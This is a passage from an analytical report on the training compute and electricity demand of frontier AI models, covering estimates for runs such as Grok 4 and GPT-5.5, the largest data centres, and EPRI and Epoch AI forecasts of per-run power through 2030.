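There is no figure for Grok 5 either. In November 2025, Musk said it would have 6 trillion weights, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, and planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that it was still unreleased in December. Musk had said in November that it might need another two or three months.

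Estimates for many models released before then are not much better. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence, and it labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, "Speculative". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had only Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so its estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of nine.

Grok 3 was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected from earlier trends that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If that projection is roughly right, Grok 4 holds the record for estimated training compute mainly because nobody outside the companies can estimate the figures for newer models.

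The only figure for the newer generation comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. His *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts "probably Mythos 5", and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 2.6 times the estimate for Grok 4. This is an outsider's inference from hardware and prices. It also fits poorly with his guess that Mythos 5 took at most four times the pretraining compute of Opus 4. If he means the original Opus 4, and Epoch AI's speculative figure for that model is right, pretraining Mythos 5 took at most 6 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half of his 1.3 × 10^27 estimate.

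Even an exact compute figure would leave a run's power uncertain. Suppose a developer did 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP on GB200 chips at 35 percent utilisation, with each chip needing about 2,500 watts at the grid connection. In 16-bit arithmetic over 100 days, the run would need about 172,000 chips and 430 MW. In 8-bit arithmetic over 150 days, it would need about 57,000 chips and 145 MW, little more than the power for Grok 3's training run.

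### Why GPT-5 took less computation than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, even though OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in which uses of extra compute were worthwhile.

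Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. Tripling it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining, and because post-training was so small, this added very little to the total computation. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance, though the saving depends on the benchmark.

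It illustrates this with round numbers. GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could have matched it. A run with a tenth of the computation draws about a tenth of the power if it uses the same type of chip and lasts as long.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model than it did from the smaller run, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Post-training requires designing good training tasks and running many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a large model. OpenAI was under pressure to release something because Anthropic's models had been ahead at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

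The cost of serving users may also have mattered. According to Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 for GPT-4o. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that OpenAI had too few of Nvidia's newer 72-GPU racks to offer a larger model to all its users. Epoch AI is less sure that this was decisive, because a developer can train a large model and then use it to teach a smaller, cheaper one.

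Developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies were putting a lot of computation into experiments to find out which training methods worked before committing to long pretraining runs. Grok 4 shows the risk of skipping such experiments. Its training run was the largest known, but testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

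### Whether large runs have returned

Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute and grows at that rate, it matches pretraining after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training compute doubles the compute for the whole run, so developers can no longer scale up post-training without making the whole run much larger. Epoch AI therefore thought that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5.

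It also gave reasons this might not happen. Developers could run short of good text for pretraining or of tasks for reinforcement learning. Training compute is also hard to define, because a large model may generate the training data for a small one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's own training should count.

Without a figure for GPT-6, nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction directly, but circumstantial evidence favours it. The online commentary *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* dates the return of notably larger models to late 2025 and names Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as the likely first examples. By April 2026, Musk's company was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion weights.

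The best evidence is for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI says it trained on Nvidia GB200 systems at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 29 April 2026). OpenAI gives no chip count, but the size of the site at the time sets a rough limit on the number.

Epoch AI puts Abilene at about 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025 until at least late March 2026. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, and a GB200 counts as 2.53 of them, so the site had about 100,000 GB200s. With servers and networking, each needs about 2,090 watts:

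100,000 chips × 2,090 W ≈ 210 MW of IT power

Cooling and electrical losses raise this to between 250 and 290 MW, depending on whether the peak PUE is 1.2 or 1.4. If GPT-5.5's run used the whole site, it drew roughly two and a half times as much power as Grok 3's. Growth of 2.1x a year from Grok 3's 110 MW would have reached about 260 MW by then, so a run on that scale would have matched the trend.

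In 16-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilisation, the whole site could do about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and would pass Grok 4's total after 67. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 took slightly less compute to train than Grok 4, so GPT-5.5 could easily have exceeded GPT-4.5. Nesov's figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would take 87 days in 8-bit arithmetic or 174 days in 16-bit, which is longer than the four months between the site reaching that size and OpenAI's announcement.

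However, the run may have used only part of the site, and OpenAI may have done some of the training elsewhere or started from a model it had already pretrained. The timing is also unclear. *GPT-6*, a timeline on LifeArchitect.ai, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was using Abilene to train what he thought would be "the best model in the world". The timeline assumes he meant GPT-6, but GPT-5.5 came out within weeks and fits the description at least as well.

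An earlier statement from xAI suggests a similar power level. On 17 February 2025, with about 200,000 chips online, xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", according to Epoch AI. A single job on 150,000 H100s would need about 220 MW of IT power, or 260 MW with cooling and losses. xAI didn't say which model the jobs were for, or whether they were training jobs. This statement and the Abilene figures together make it likely that a training run exceeded 200 MW by early 2026, but no such run has been documented.

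### The largest sites

Data centres are much easier to study than training runs because they are visible from space and need permits. The table lists the five largest data centres by IT power in Epoch AI's data from late November 2026. xAI is now part of SpaceX and operates as SpaceXAI.

| Site | Who uses it | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
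| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The order had changed within the month. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, lists New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW.

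When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the server power drawn per chip. Otherwise it estimates IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The chip method is more reliable but often isn't possible. Epoch AI estimates that its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. That range is 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 and 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle, which overlap too much to tell which site is larger.

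These figures are for IT power. With Epoch AI's default peak PUEs, facility power would be about 1,740 MW at Colossus 2 and 1,240 MW at Amazon's New Carlisle data centre.

New Carlisle has 26 percent more power than Abilene but 20 percent less computing capacity because its chips are less energy-efficient. Amazon filled New Carlisle with its own Trainium2, which Epoch AI considers about as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 generation, while Abilene runs the newer GB200. Each megawatt of IT power supports about 750 H100-equivalents of Trainium2, compared with about 1,210 of GB200. Computing capacity is therefore a better guide than megawatts to which site could train the largest model in a given time.

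### Announced and actual capacity at Colossus 2

In January 2026, Musk said Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI analysed satellite images and found cooling for only about 350 MW, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

Even 350 MW was more than the chips could use. In the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, SpaceX described the site's first cluster as about 110,000 GB200s with about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the servers alone. Adding 14 percent for networking and other shared equipment gives 239 MW, less than a quarter of what Musk had announced. Operators can install cooling equipment months before the chips it is meant for.

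The site did grow quickly after that, as the figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and its November data show.

| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |

The site's total power, including cooling and losses, probably passed 1 GW by June, five months after Musk said it had. Its IT power alone passed 1 GW in the autumn.

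Musk has since made two larger claims. On 29 November he said that a new high-voltage connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power utility, would bring almost 1 GW more. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found that the utility had not confirmed that amount, and that its last documented approval was for "above 100 MW". The new supply also might not add computing, since the site runs partly on gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi and grid power could replace some of them.

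A week later, Musk said that the site's IT power would double in about 30 days. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, calculates the doubled power as about 2.5 GW. In August, Epoch AI had projected 1,531 MW for early 2027. After the January announcement, it seems sensible to wait for satellite images or another company filing before using the 2.5 GW figure.

### How fast the records are rising

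Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3x a year, compared with 2.3x for IT power. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in computing capacity per watt:

3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43

That is an improvement of 43 percent a year, close to the 40 percent Epoch AI found for leading AI chips. The agreement may be partly luck, because the compute trend comes from only ten records, some set by the same site as it expanded. When Epoch AI randomly varied the records' sizes and dates within plausible errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Efficiency would not have improved at the bottom of that range, and would have more than doubled each year at the top.

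The two records can also belong to different sites, so the ratio doesn't follow any actual sequence of machines. Musk's two sites allow a more direct comparison. The original Colossus opened with about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and Colossus 2 had 1,180 a little over two years later. The improvement was about 25 percent a year, in line with the gain from the H100 to the next generation of chips. The true rate for whole sites is probably below 43 percent.

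Growth in the size of the largest data centre may also pause. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expected several very large projects to begin opening.

### Why a site's capacity is not the power of a run

The largest site might well host the largest training run, but the run's power would differ from the site's 1,246 MW for several reasons.

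Epoch AI estimates that a site's average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. For Colossus 2, that would be 750 to 1,000 MW of IT power. A site can also have capacity before it has the chips to use it. *xAI's Colossus 2*, published by SemiAnalysis in September 2025, noted that the building would soon be ready but xAI still had to raise the money for the GPUs.

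Colossus 2 also has at least three users: SpaceXAI, its direct competitor Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers. According to 凤凰网, SpaceX's filing describes an agreement with Anthropic covering about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. The three phases of Colossus 2 in the prospectus total about 440,000 GPUs. If all of Anthropic's GPUs were at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI and Cursor would have had about 115,000 there in June, which need roughly 250 MW. But the agreement may also cover the original Colossus, which Anthropic has rented in full since May 2026. In that case, SpaceXAI and Cursor had considerably more GPUs at Colossus 2.

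SpaceXAI splits its own share further. In April 2026, Musk listed seven models training on Colossus 2 at the same time. Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2* reproduces the list: an image and video model called Imagine V2, two models of 1 trillion weights, two of 1.5 trillion, one of 6 trillion and one of 10 trillion. The site had about 490 MW of IT power that month. If the largest model used half of it, its run would have needed 245 MW, about the same as GPT-5.5 on the whole of Abilene.

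Large sites are attractive partly because they can do many jobs at once. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could already do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. A developer could use that capacity for one large run, dozens of experiments or serving users. OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

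That split allows another rough check on the size of OpenAI's runs. The company used about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so about 950 MW went to research and development. If final training runs took 9.6 percent of that, the share Denain and Wu estimated for 2024, they would have averaged 91 MW over a year. A single four-month run using the same energy would draw about 270 MW. The share may have changed since 2024 and OpenAI trains more than one model a year, so this shows only that the company had enough research computing for a run of a few hundred megawatts. A four-month run at 1 GW would have taken more than a third of its research computing for the year.

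### Why a site is not a ceiling either

A run can also be larger than any one site. Google has already trained single models across several data centres, which matters most for Gemini 4. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's largest site in Epoch AI's data had about 310,000 H100-equivalents, less than half as many as the largest sites at the time. Google DeepMind did not necessarily have smaller runs, though, because it had an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other developer except perhaps OpenAI. Four of its sites, at Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln in Nebraska and Council Bluffs just across the border in Iowa, together had about 510,000 by June 2026.

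Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and generally stand less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. One site in its list can therefore contain several separate clusters, none of which could train a model on all the site's chips. Neighbouring projects can also count as separate sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and that Microsoft took over an adjacent 900 MW project. A single run could use both sites if the two companies connected their buildings.

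A firmer upper limit is the total capacity available to the developer, though no company could use all of it for training without shutting down its products. OpenAI's limit at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 GW, roughly nine times the IT power at Abilene when GPT-5.5 was in training.

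## Projections of per-run power to 2030

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI published the most detailed forecast of the power a single training run will need. It projects that the largest run will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The range depends on three assumed growth rates and a starting value of about 80 MW, and modest changes to any of them change the 2030 figure by gigawatts.

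### How the forecast is built

The forecast divides growth in training compute by growth in duration and in energy efficiency. EPRI gave each of the three a range.

| Factor | Recent growth per year | Assumed growth per year | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x | The trend for top 10 models since 2018 continues |
| Energy efficiency | 26% to 40% | 33% to 52% | The low figure averages two chip trends, and the high one adds a doubling over five years from 8-bit training |
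| Duration | 26% to 50% | 10% to 20% | Runs already last 100 days or more, and competition discourages much longer ones |

The middle of each range gives:

4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6

EPRI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each factor from its range and calculates the resulting growth in power. The median result was 2.6x a year, and 80 percent of the results fell between 2.2x and 2.9x. Combining the most extreme values would give 2.0x or 3.3x, but random draws rarely put all three factors at their extremes together.

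EPRI assumed log-normal distributions, which means that the logarithm of each growth factor follows a bell curve. If each range in the table covers 90 percent of its curve, the standard formula reproduces the published result of 2.2x to 2.9x, and training compute accounts for almost four fifths of the variance.

The simulation probably understates the uncertainty in efficiency and duration. It uses EPRI's two efficiency scenarios as a range, although EPRI describes them as plausible scenarios and says they are not bounds. However, the simulation overstates the likelihood of the highest power figures, because it draws the three factors independently and so pairs fast compute growth with short runs as often as with long ones. Longer runs add compute, so compute growth and run length should tend to rise together.

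### The starting value and the end date

The 4 to 16 GW range follows from 80 MW at the start of 2025 and five years of growth:

80 MW × 2.2^5 ≈ 4.1 GW

80 MW × 2.9^5 ≈ 16.4 GW

This projection starts from 80 MW, EPRI's fitted value for the largest run. The range would be higher if the projection started from EPRI's rounded baseline of 100 MW or from the 150 MW EPRI gives for Grok 3.

| Power at the start of 2025 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
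|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW (fitted line) | 0.9 to 2.0 GW | 4.1 to 16.4 GW | 9 to 48 GW |
| 100 MW (rounded baseline) | 1.1 to 2.4 GW | 5.2 to 20.5 GW | 11 to 59 GW |
| 150 MW (Grok 3) | 1.6 to 3.7 GW | 7.7 to 30.8 GW | 17 to 89 GW |

Only the first row matches the published figures, so "by 2030" must mean by the start of that year. The forecast more than doubles during 2030. Epoch AI says in its summary that the largest runs "in 2030" will likely draw 4 to 16 GW, which a reader could easily take to include December, but by then the same growth rates give 9 to 48 GW.

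The last row assumes that the largest run stays as far above the fitted line as Grok 3 was, but one unusually large run is weak evidence for that. The central estimate is about 9 GW at the start of 2030, based on growth of 2.6x a year from 80 MW.

### Whether compute can keep growing 4.2x a year

Five years of growth at 4.2x a year would multiply the compute of the largest run by about 1,300. EPRI expects the growth to slow, "almost certainly by the 2030s", and treats the constant rate as a simplification. The 2030 power figure depends heavily on the growth rate. If compute grew by 3x a year and the other factors stayed at their middle values, the largest run would need only 1.7 GW at the start of 2030. At 5x a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models since 2020, it would need about 21 GW.

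Cost is the most obvious obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre has cost $35 billion for about 1.1 GW. At that price, a site for a run of 4 to 16 GW would cost roughly $130 billion to $510 billion. The run would account for only part of that, because the owner can use the chips for other work afterwards. If the site lasted five years and the run took 200 days, the run's share would be $14 billion to $56 billion, far more than the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

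The supply of chips may be a harder limit. OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 4.1x a year. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. OpenAI has therefore been taking a growing share of the world's supply, and it had about 6 percent of global AI power capacity at the end of 2025. If both growth rates held for four more years, its share would approach half, so its competitors could not all grow as fast.

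Epoch AI argues that continued scaling would require the worldwide build-out of computing to speed up. It thinks this would take dramatic economic changes, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Larger projects also take longer to build, and Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's spending reaches a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but these delays would push it back to about 2035.

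These limits apply to a developer's total computing capacity, but a single run can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, so that share could rise. Epoch AI also makes this point and thinks developers could still increase training compute by 5x a year for a while. That would leave them less computing capacity for experiments, which seem to have been the better use of it in 2025.

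Total AI capacity also limits how many developers can carry out runs at this scale. EPRI projects just over 100 GW worldwide by 2030. Five developers with runs of 16 GW each would use 80 GW, leaving little for serving users. EPRI seems to recognise this, because it assumes at most 5 GW per run when it discusses several competing runs. But its projected total now looks too low, because it started from 10 GW in 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated about 30 GW for the end of that year. If capacity grew from there by 60 to 70 percent a year, the rate EPRI considers most plausible, it would reach 200 to 250 GW by the end of 2029. That would accommodate a single run at the top of EPRI's range more easily than the total EPRI projected.

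Developers could run short of training data before they run short of money. Some researchers, including OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, have said that the gains from larger pretraining are levelling off. EPRI replies that there is enough text for several more years of growth, and large amounts of video, images and audio. It also expects reinforcement learning to use more compute, because OpenAI has reported steady improvement from larger amounts of reinforcement learning. This reply seems reasonable for compute, but its implications for power are less clear. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating attempts at tasks, which many separate sites can do with less communication. A run could therefore follow the compute trend without drawing all its power in one place.

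Reasoning models raise a related doubt because they improve when they do more computation for each answer, so developers might put computing power into inference instead of training. EPRI cites a theoretical analysis by Epoch AI in which the best split between the two is roughly equal, because a better-trained model needs less computation per answer. If so, using more computing power for inference would justify using more for training. The analysis is a simplified model, but it is consistent with developers' behaviour so far, including OpenAI's about equal split of computing between research and inference in 2025.

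### How long a run can get

The assumption about duration explains most of the difference between the forecast and the historical trend. If runs kept getting 26 percent longer each year, the middle values for compute and efficiency would have power growing 2.3x a year instead of 2.6x and reaching about 6 GW at the start of 2030 instead of 9 GW.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that there is a limit to how long a training run should last. A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date can start early to get more training time, or wait for better chips and methods. A run that starts too early will produce a worse model than a competitor's run that starts later and finishes on the same day.

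If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of length *L* that ends on a fixed date achieves:

effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

"Effective" compute counts better methods as if they were extra operations. The first factor is the time spent training, and the second is the progress the developer gave up by starting early. The product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues put *g* at 0.28 per year for computation per dollar and 0.54 for training methods. These add up to 0.82, so the best length for a training run is 1/0.82, or 1.2 years (between 14 and 15 months). If only computation per dollar improved, the best length would be 3.6 years. They based the estimate for training methods on image recognition and warned that progress in language models might be faster.

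Epoch AI has since updated the calculation and now estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, while computation per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35. The best length for a training run falls to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Training time for leading language models has been growing by a factor of 1.4 each year and would reach that length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

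Going slightly past the limit makes little difference, because the curve is flat near its peak. The table shows the formula's results for runs of different lengths with the same budget.

| Length of run | Share of the maximum, 2022 estimates | Share of the maximum, updated estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 49% | 71% |
| 200 days | 78% | 97% |
| 400 days | 99% | 90% |

On the updated estimates, extending a run from 100 to 200 days yields a third more effective compute, and extending it further adds almost nothing. This supports EPRI's assumption quite well, since growth in run length of 15 percent a year takes runs from 100 days to 200 by 2030.

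The model leaves out several things that would shorten runs further. Hardware faults and software bugs can make a developer discard part of a long run, and uncertainty about future progress makes long commitments riskier. A developer that rents its chips has reason to wait and then use more of them for a shorter time. EPRI also cites competitive pressure, since the leading companies were releasing new models every couple of months. The longest disclosed run among recent large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B.

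Growing budgets can also shorten the best length for a training run. If a developer has to buy all its chips before it starts, it gains by waiting for a larger budget, and the 2022 estimates give a best length of only 6.5 months. If it can add chips during the run, the best length is 10.2 months. Sevilla and colleagues added this second case in May 2026.

The model's most debatable assumption is that the developer fixes its training methods at the start. A team that can adopt better methods partway through loses less by starting early, so it might train for longer. Developers also build new versions by continuing to train an existing AI model, which makes it hard to say when one run ends and another begins.

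If training durations follow Epoch AI's estimates exactly, they will grow by 1.4x a year until May 2027 and then stay constant. In that case, with the middle values for compute and efficiency, power would grow by 2.1x a year until May 2027 and by 3.0x a year afterwards. It would reach about 8 GW at the start of 2030, close to the central forecast, but would be below that forecast before then.

### A limit on duration might slow compute instead

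These projections assume that developers respond to a limit on training duration by building larger clusters. Epoch AI points out that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute.

If clusters keep growing at their historical pace, power grows by 2.2x a year and reaches 4.1 GW at the start of 2030, while compute growth slows to about 3.6x a year. If developers instead increase compute by 4.2x a year, power reaches 9 GW. Because these outcomes differ so much, EPRI included the historical trend as a separate, more conservative forecast. That forecast coincides with the low end of the main range, so two methods support 4 GW and only one supports 16 GW.

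The limited evidence on chip supply favours the slower path. A developer that responded to the duration limit by growing its clusters faster would have to do so while larger projects were taking longer to build. However, the power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's data has grown by about 2.7x a year since 2020, so growth faster than 2.2x a year would not be new.

### Efficiency could move the result either way

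If efficiency improved by 26 percent a year, the slower of the two chip trends, and number formats brought no further gain, power would grow 2.9x a year and reach 16 GW at the start of 2030. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year and developers also moved from 16-bit to 4-bit training over the five years, power would grow 2.0x a year and reach 2.4 GW. Both calculations assume that compute grows 4.2x a year and training duration grows 15 percent a year.

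The second case falls well below the published range because EPRI allowed for one doubling from shorter number formats, and a move to 4 bits could bring two. But a full doubling each time is optimistic, and the saving would shrink if developers used the gain to train larger models.

### Other projections

Other organisations have published figures for 2027 to 2030, though not all of them describe the same thing.

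| Projection | What it describes | Power |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI, main forecast | Largest run | 1 to 2 GW by 2028, 4 to 16 GW by 2030 |
| EPRI, historical trend | Largest run | 0.9 GW by 2028, 4.1 GW by 2030 |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputer | 9 GW in June 2030 |
| RAND | Training at one location | Up to 1 GW by 2028, 8 GW by 2030 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | One frontier model | 5 GW by 2027 |
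| Anthropic, July 2025 | One training run | 2 GW in 2027, 5 GW in 2028 |

Pilz and colleagues extended the trends in their supercomputer data and projected that the leading machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. That is 4,500 watts per chip, three times the figure for Colossus in 2025, so the projection includes growth in power per chip. Reaching 9 GW from Colossus's 300 MW requires growth of about 1.9x a year.

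This growth rate is lower than any in EPRI's main range, but the result is close to EPRI's central estimate because it starts from a 300 MW machine rather than an 80 MW run. The supercomputer projection is for a whole machine, so it gives the power of one run only if that run uses the entire machine.

RAND's figures, as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, imply growth of 2.8x a year between 2028 and 2030. RAND also extrapolated from the growth in training compute. Konstantin Pilz led both the RAND study and the supercomputer study, and Epoch AI staff worked on the supercomputer study and EPRI's forecast. The three projections share people, data and the assumption that past growth continues, so their rough agreement adds little confidence.

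Anthropic plans such runs itself, which makes its projections more interesting but less neutral. In a March submission to the White House's science office, Anthropic (2025) projected that training one frontier model would need networked clusters drawing about 5 GW by 2027. Reaching that even by the end of 2027 would require power to grow about 3.4x a year from Grok 3's 150 MW. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), published four months later, moved the 5 GW projection to 2028, gave 2 GW for 2027, and made both figures conditional on the United States expanding its energy supply. Both documents ask the government for faster permits and grid connections, and a large forecast strengthens the case for them.

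Anthropic's July figures fit EPRI's range only if they refer to the end of each year. EPRI's growth rates give 0.9 to 2.0 GW at the end of 2027 and 1.9 to 5.7 GW at the end of 2028. If Anthropic meant the start of each year, its figures are 2.5 to 3 times the top of the range. Anthropic expected several American companies to need similar amounts, for a total of 20 to 25 GW in 2028. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that training a single model "will soon require gigawatts of power", but did not give a year.

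The growth of leading clusters suggests a similar date for 5 GW. They grew from about 24,000 A100s in 2022 to 100,000 H100s in 2024, and EPRI lists a plan for 400,000 Blackwell chips and 1.2 GW at Abilene in 2026. Each step raises the theoretical 16-bit speed 10- to 14-fold. Another 12-fold step by 2028 would need about 5 GW if chips became three times as efficient in those two years, or about 7 GW if their efficiency improved by 40 percent a year. That step might well take until 2030, and three clusters are weak evidence of a trend. The calculation also assumes that one run uses the whole site.

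Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3x a year. That is slower than the 2.6x a year in EPRI's central estimate, but the record starts from a much higher level. If it kept growing at this rate from 1,246 MW in late November 2026, it would reach 3 GW at the start of 2028 and 16 GW at the start of 2030. A 16 GW site could power almost any run in EPRI's range, but the largest sites now serve several customers and many jobs at once.

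### The forecast against late 2026

Nearly two years of the forecast period have passed. Growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year from 80 MW at the start of 2025 gives about 370 to 620 MW for the largest run in early December 2026. EPRI's data list each run under its model's release date, so this range should be compared with the training runs of models already released, not with runs still in progress.

Poleg's chart still peaked at just over 100 MW in August 2026, but it leaves out the whole 2026 generation of models.

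GPT-5.5 is a better test of the forecast, which gives 230 to 330 MW for April 2026, when the model was released. OpenAI trained it at the Abilene site, which could then supply an estimated 250 to 290 MW. A run using the whole site would have matched the forecast, but one using half would have drawn at most 145 MW, about the same as Grok 3 by EPRI's figures, which would mean that the largest known run had hardly grown in more than a year.

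A run of 370 to 620 MW would need between 150,000 and 250,000 GB200 chips, at 2,500 watts per chip including cooling and losses. Each of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's data could power that many. This is consistent with the forecast, which would have failed if data centres had stopped growing in 2025, but it does not show whether anyone has carried out a run of that size.

Growth in training compute of 4.2x a year from either GPT-4 or Grok 3 gives about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest model in December 2026. A 150-day run of that size on GB200s at 35 percent utilisation would draw about 1 GW in 16-bit arithmetic or 500 MW in 8-bit. The 8-bit figure is in the middle of the power forecast's range, so the forecast fits the compute trend if developers have moved to 8-bit training. No released model has a public compute estimate near 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The only estimate for a 2026 model,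 an outsider's 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5, is less than a third of that.

If training durations are still growing by 1.4x a year, as in Epoch AI's data, the largest run should now draw about 340 MW. A disclosed figure slightly below 370 MW would therefore be weak evidence against the forecast for 2030. A figure below 200 MW would be much stronger evidence, because it would imply growth of less than 1.6x a year since the start of 2025.

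Anthropic's first projection, a 5 GW run at the start of 2027, looks less plausible. It would need almost three times the total power of Colossus 2, the largest site in operation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's entire capacity was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, after roughly tripling in both 2024 and 2025. If that capacity tripled again in 2026, a 5 GW run would use most of it. Anthropic's revised figure of 2 GW in 2027 is still possible, but no existing site can supply that much power, so the run would need a new site or several sites together.

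Satellite images and permits can show whether enough capacity exists for the 1 to 2 GW runs forecast for 2028, but not how much of it one run uses, how long the run lasts or which number format it uses. Outsiders would learn more about the forecast from one developer's chip count and start and end dates for a run than from another year of site data.

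## Whether one run can be given that much power

The forecast that one run will demand 4 to 16 GW by 2030 does not account for limits on supply. EPRI isn't sure that a 10 GW run will be feasible by then, even if the developer spreads it over several sites. It thinks getting more than a few gigawatts at a single site may be extremely difficult. Most of the debate is about the United States, where the largest known sites are.

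### Queues, equipment and public opposition

Before a data centre or power plant connects to the grid, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of power and which lines or substations would need upgrading. These studies have a long backlog. According to Works in Progress, the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, puts the wait for large data centres requesting above 200 MW at more than 55 months. At that pace, a developer who applied in December 2026 would get a connection in July 2031 at the earliest. A run in 2030 would therefore have to rely on connections already requested or on power from somewhere else.

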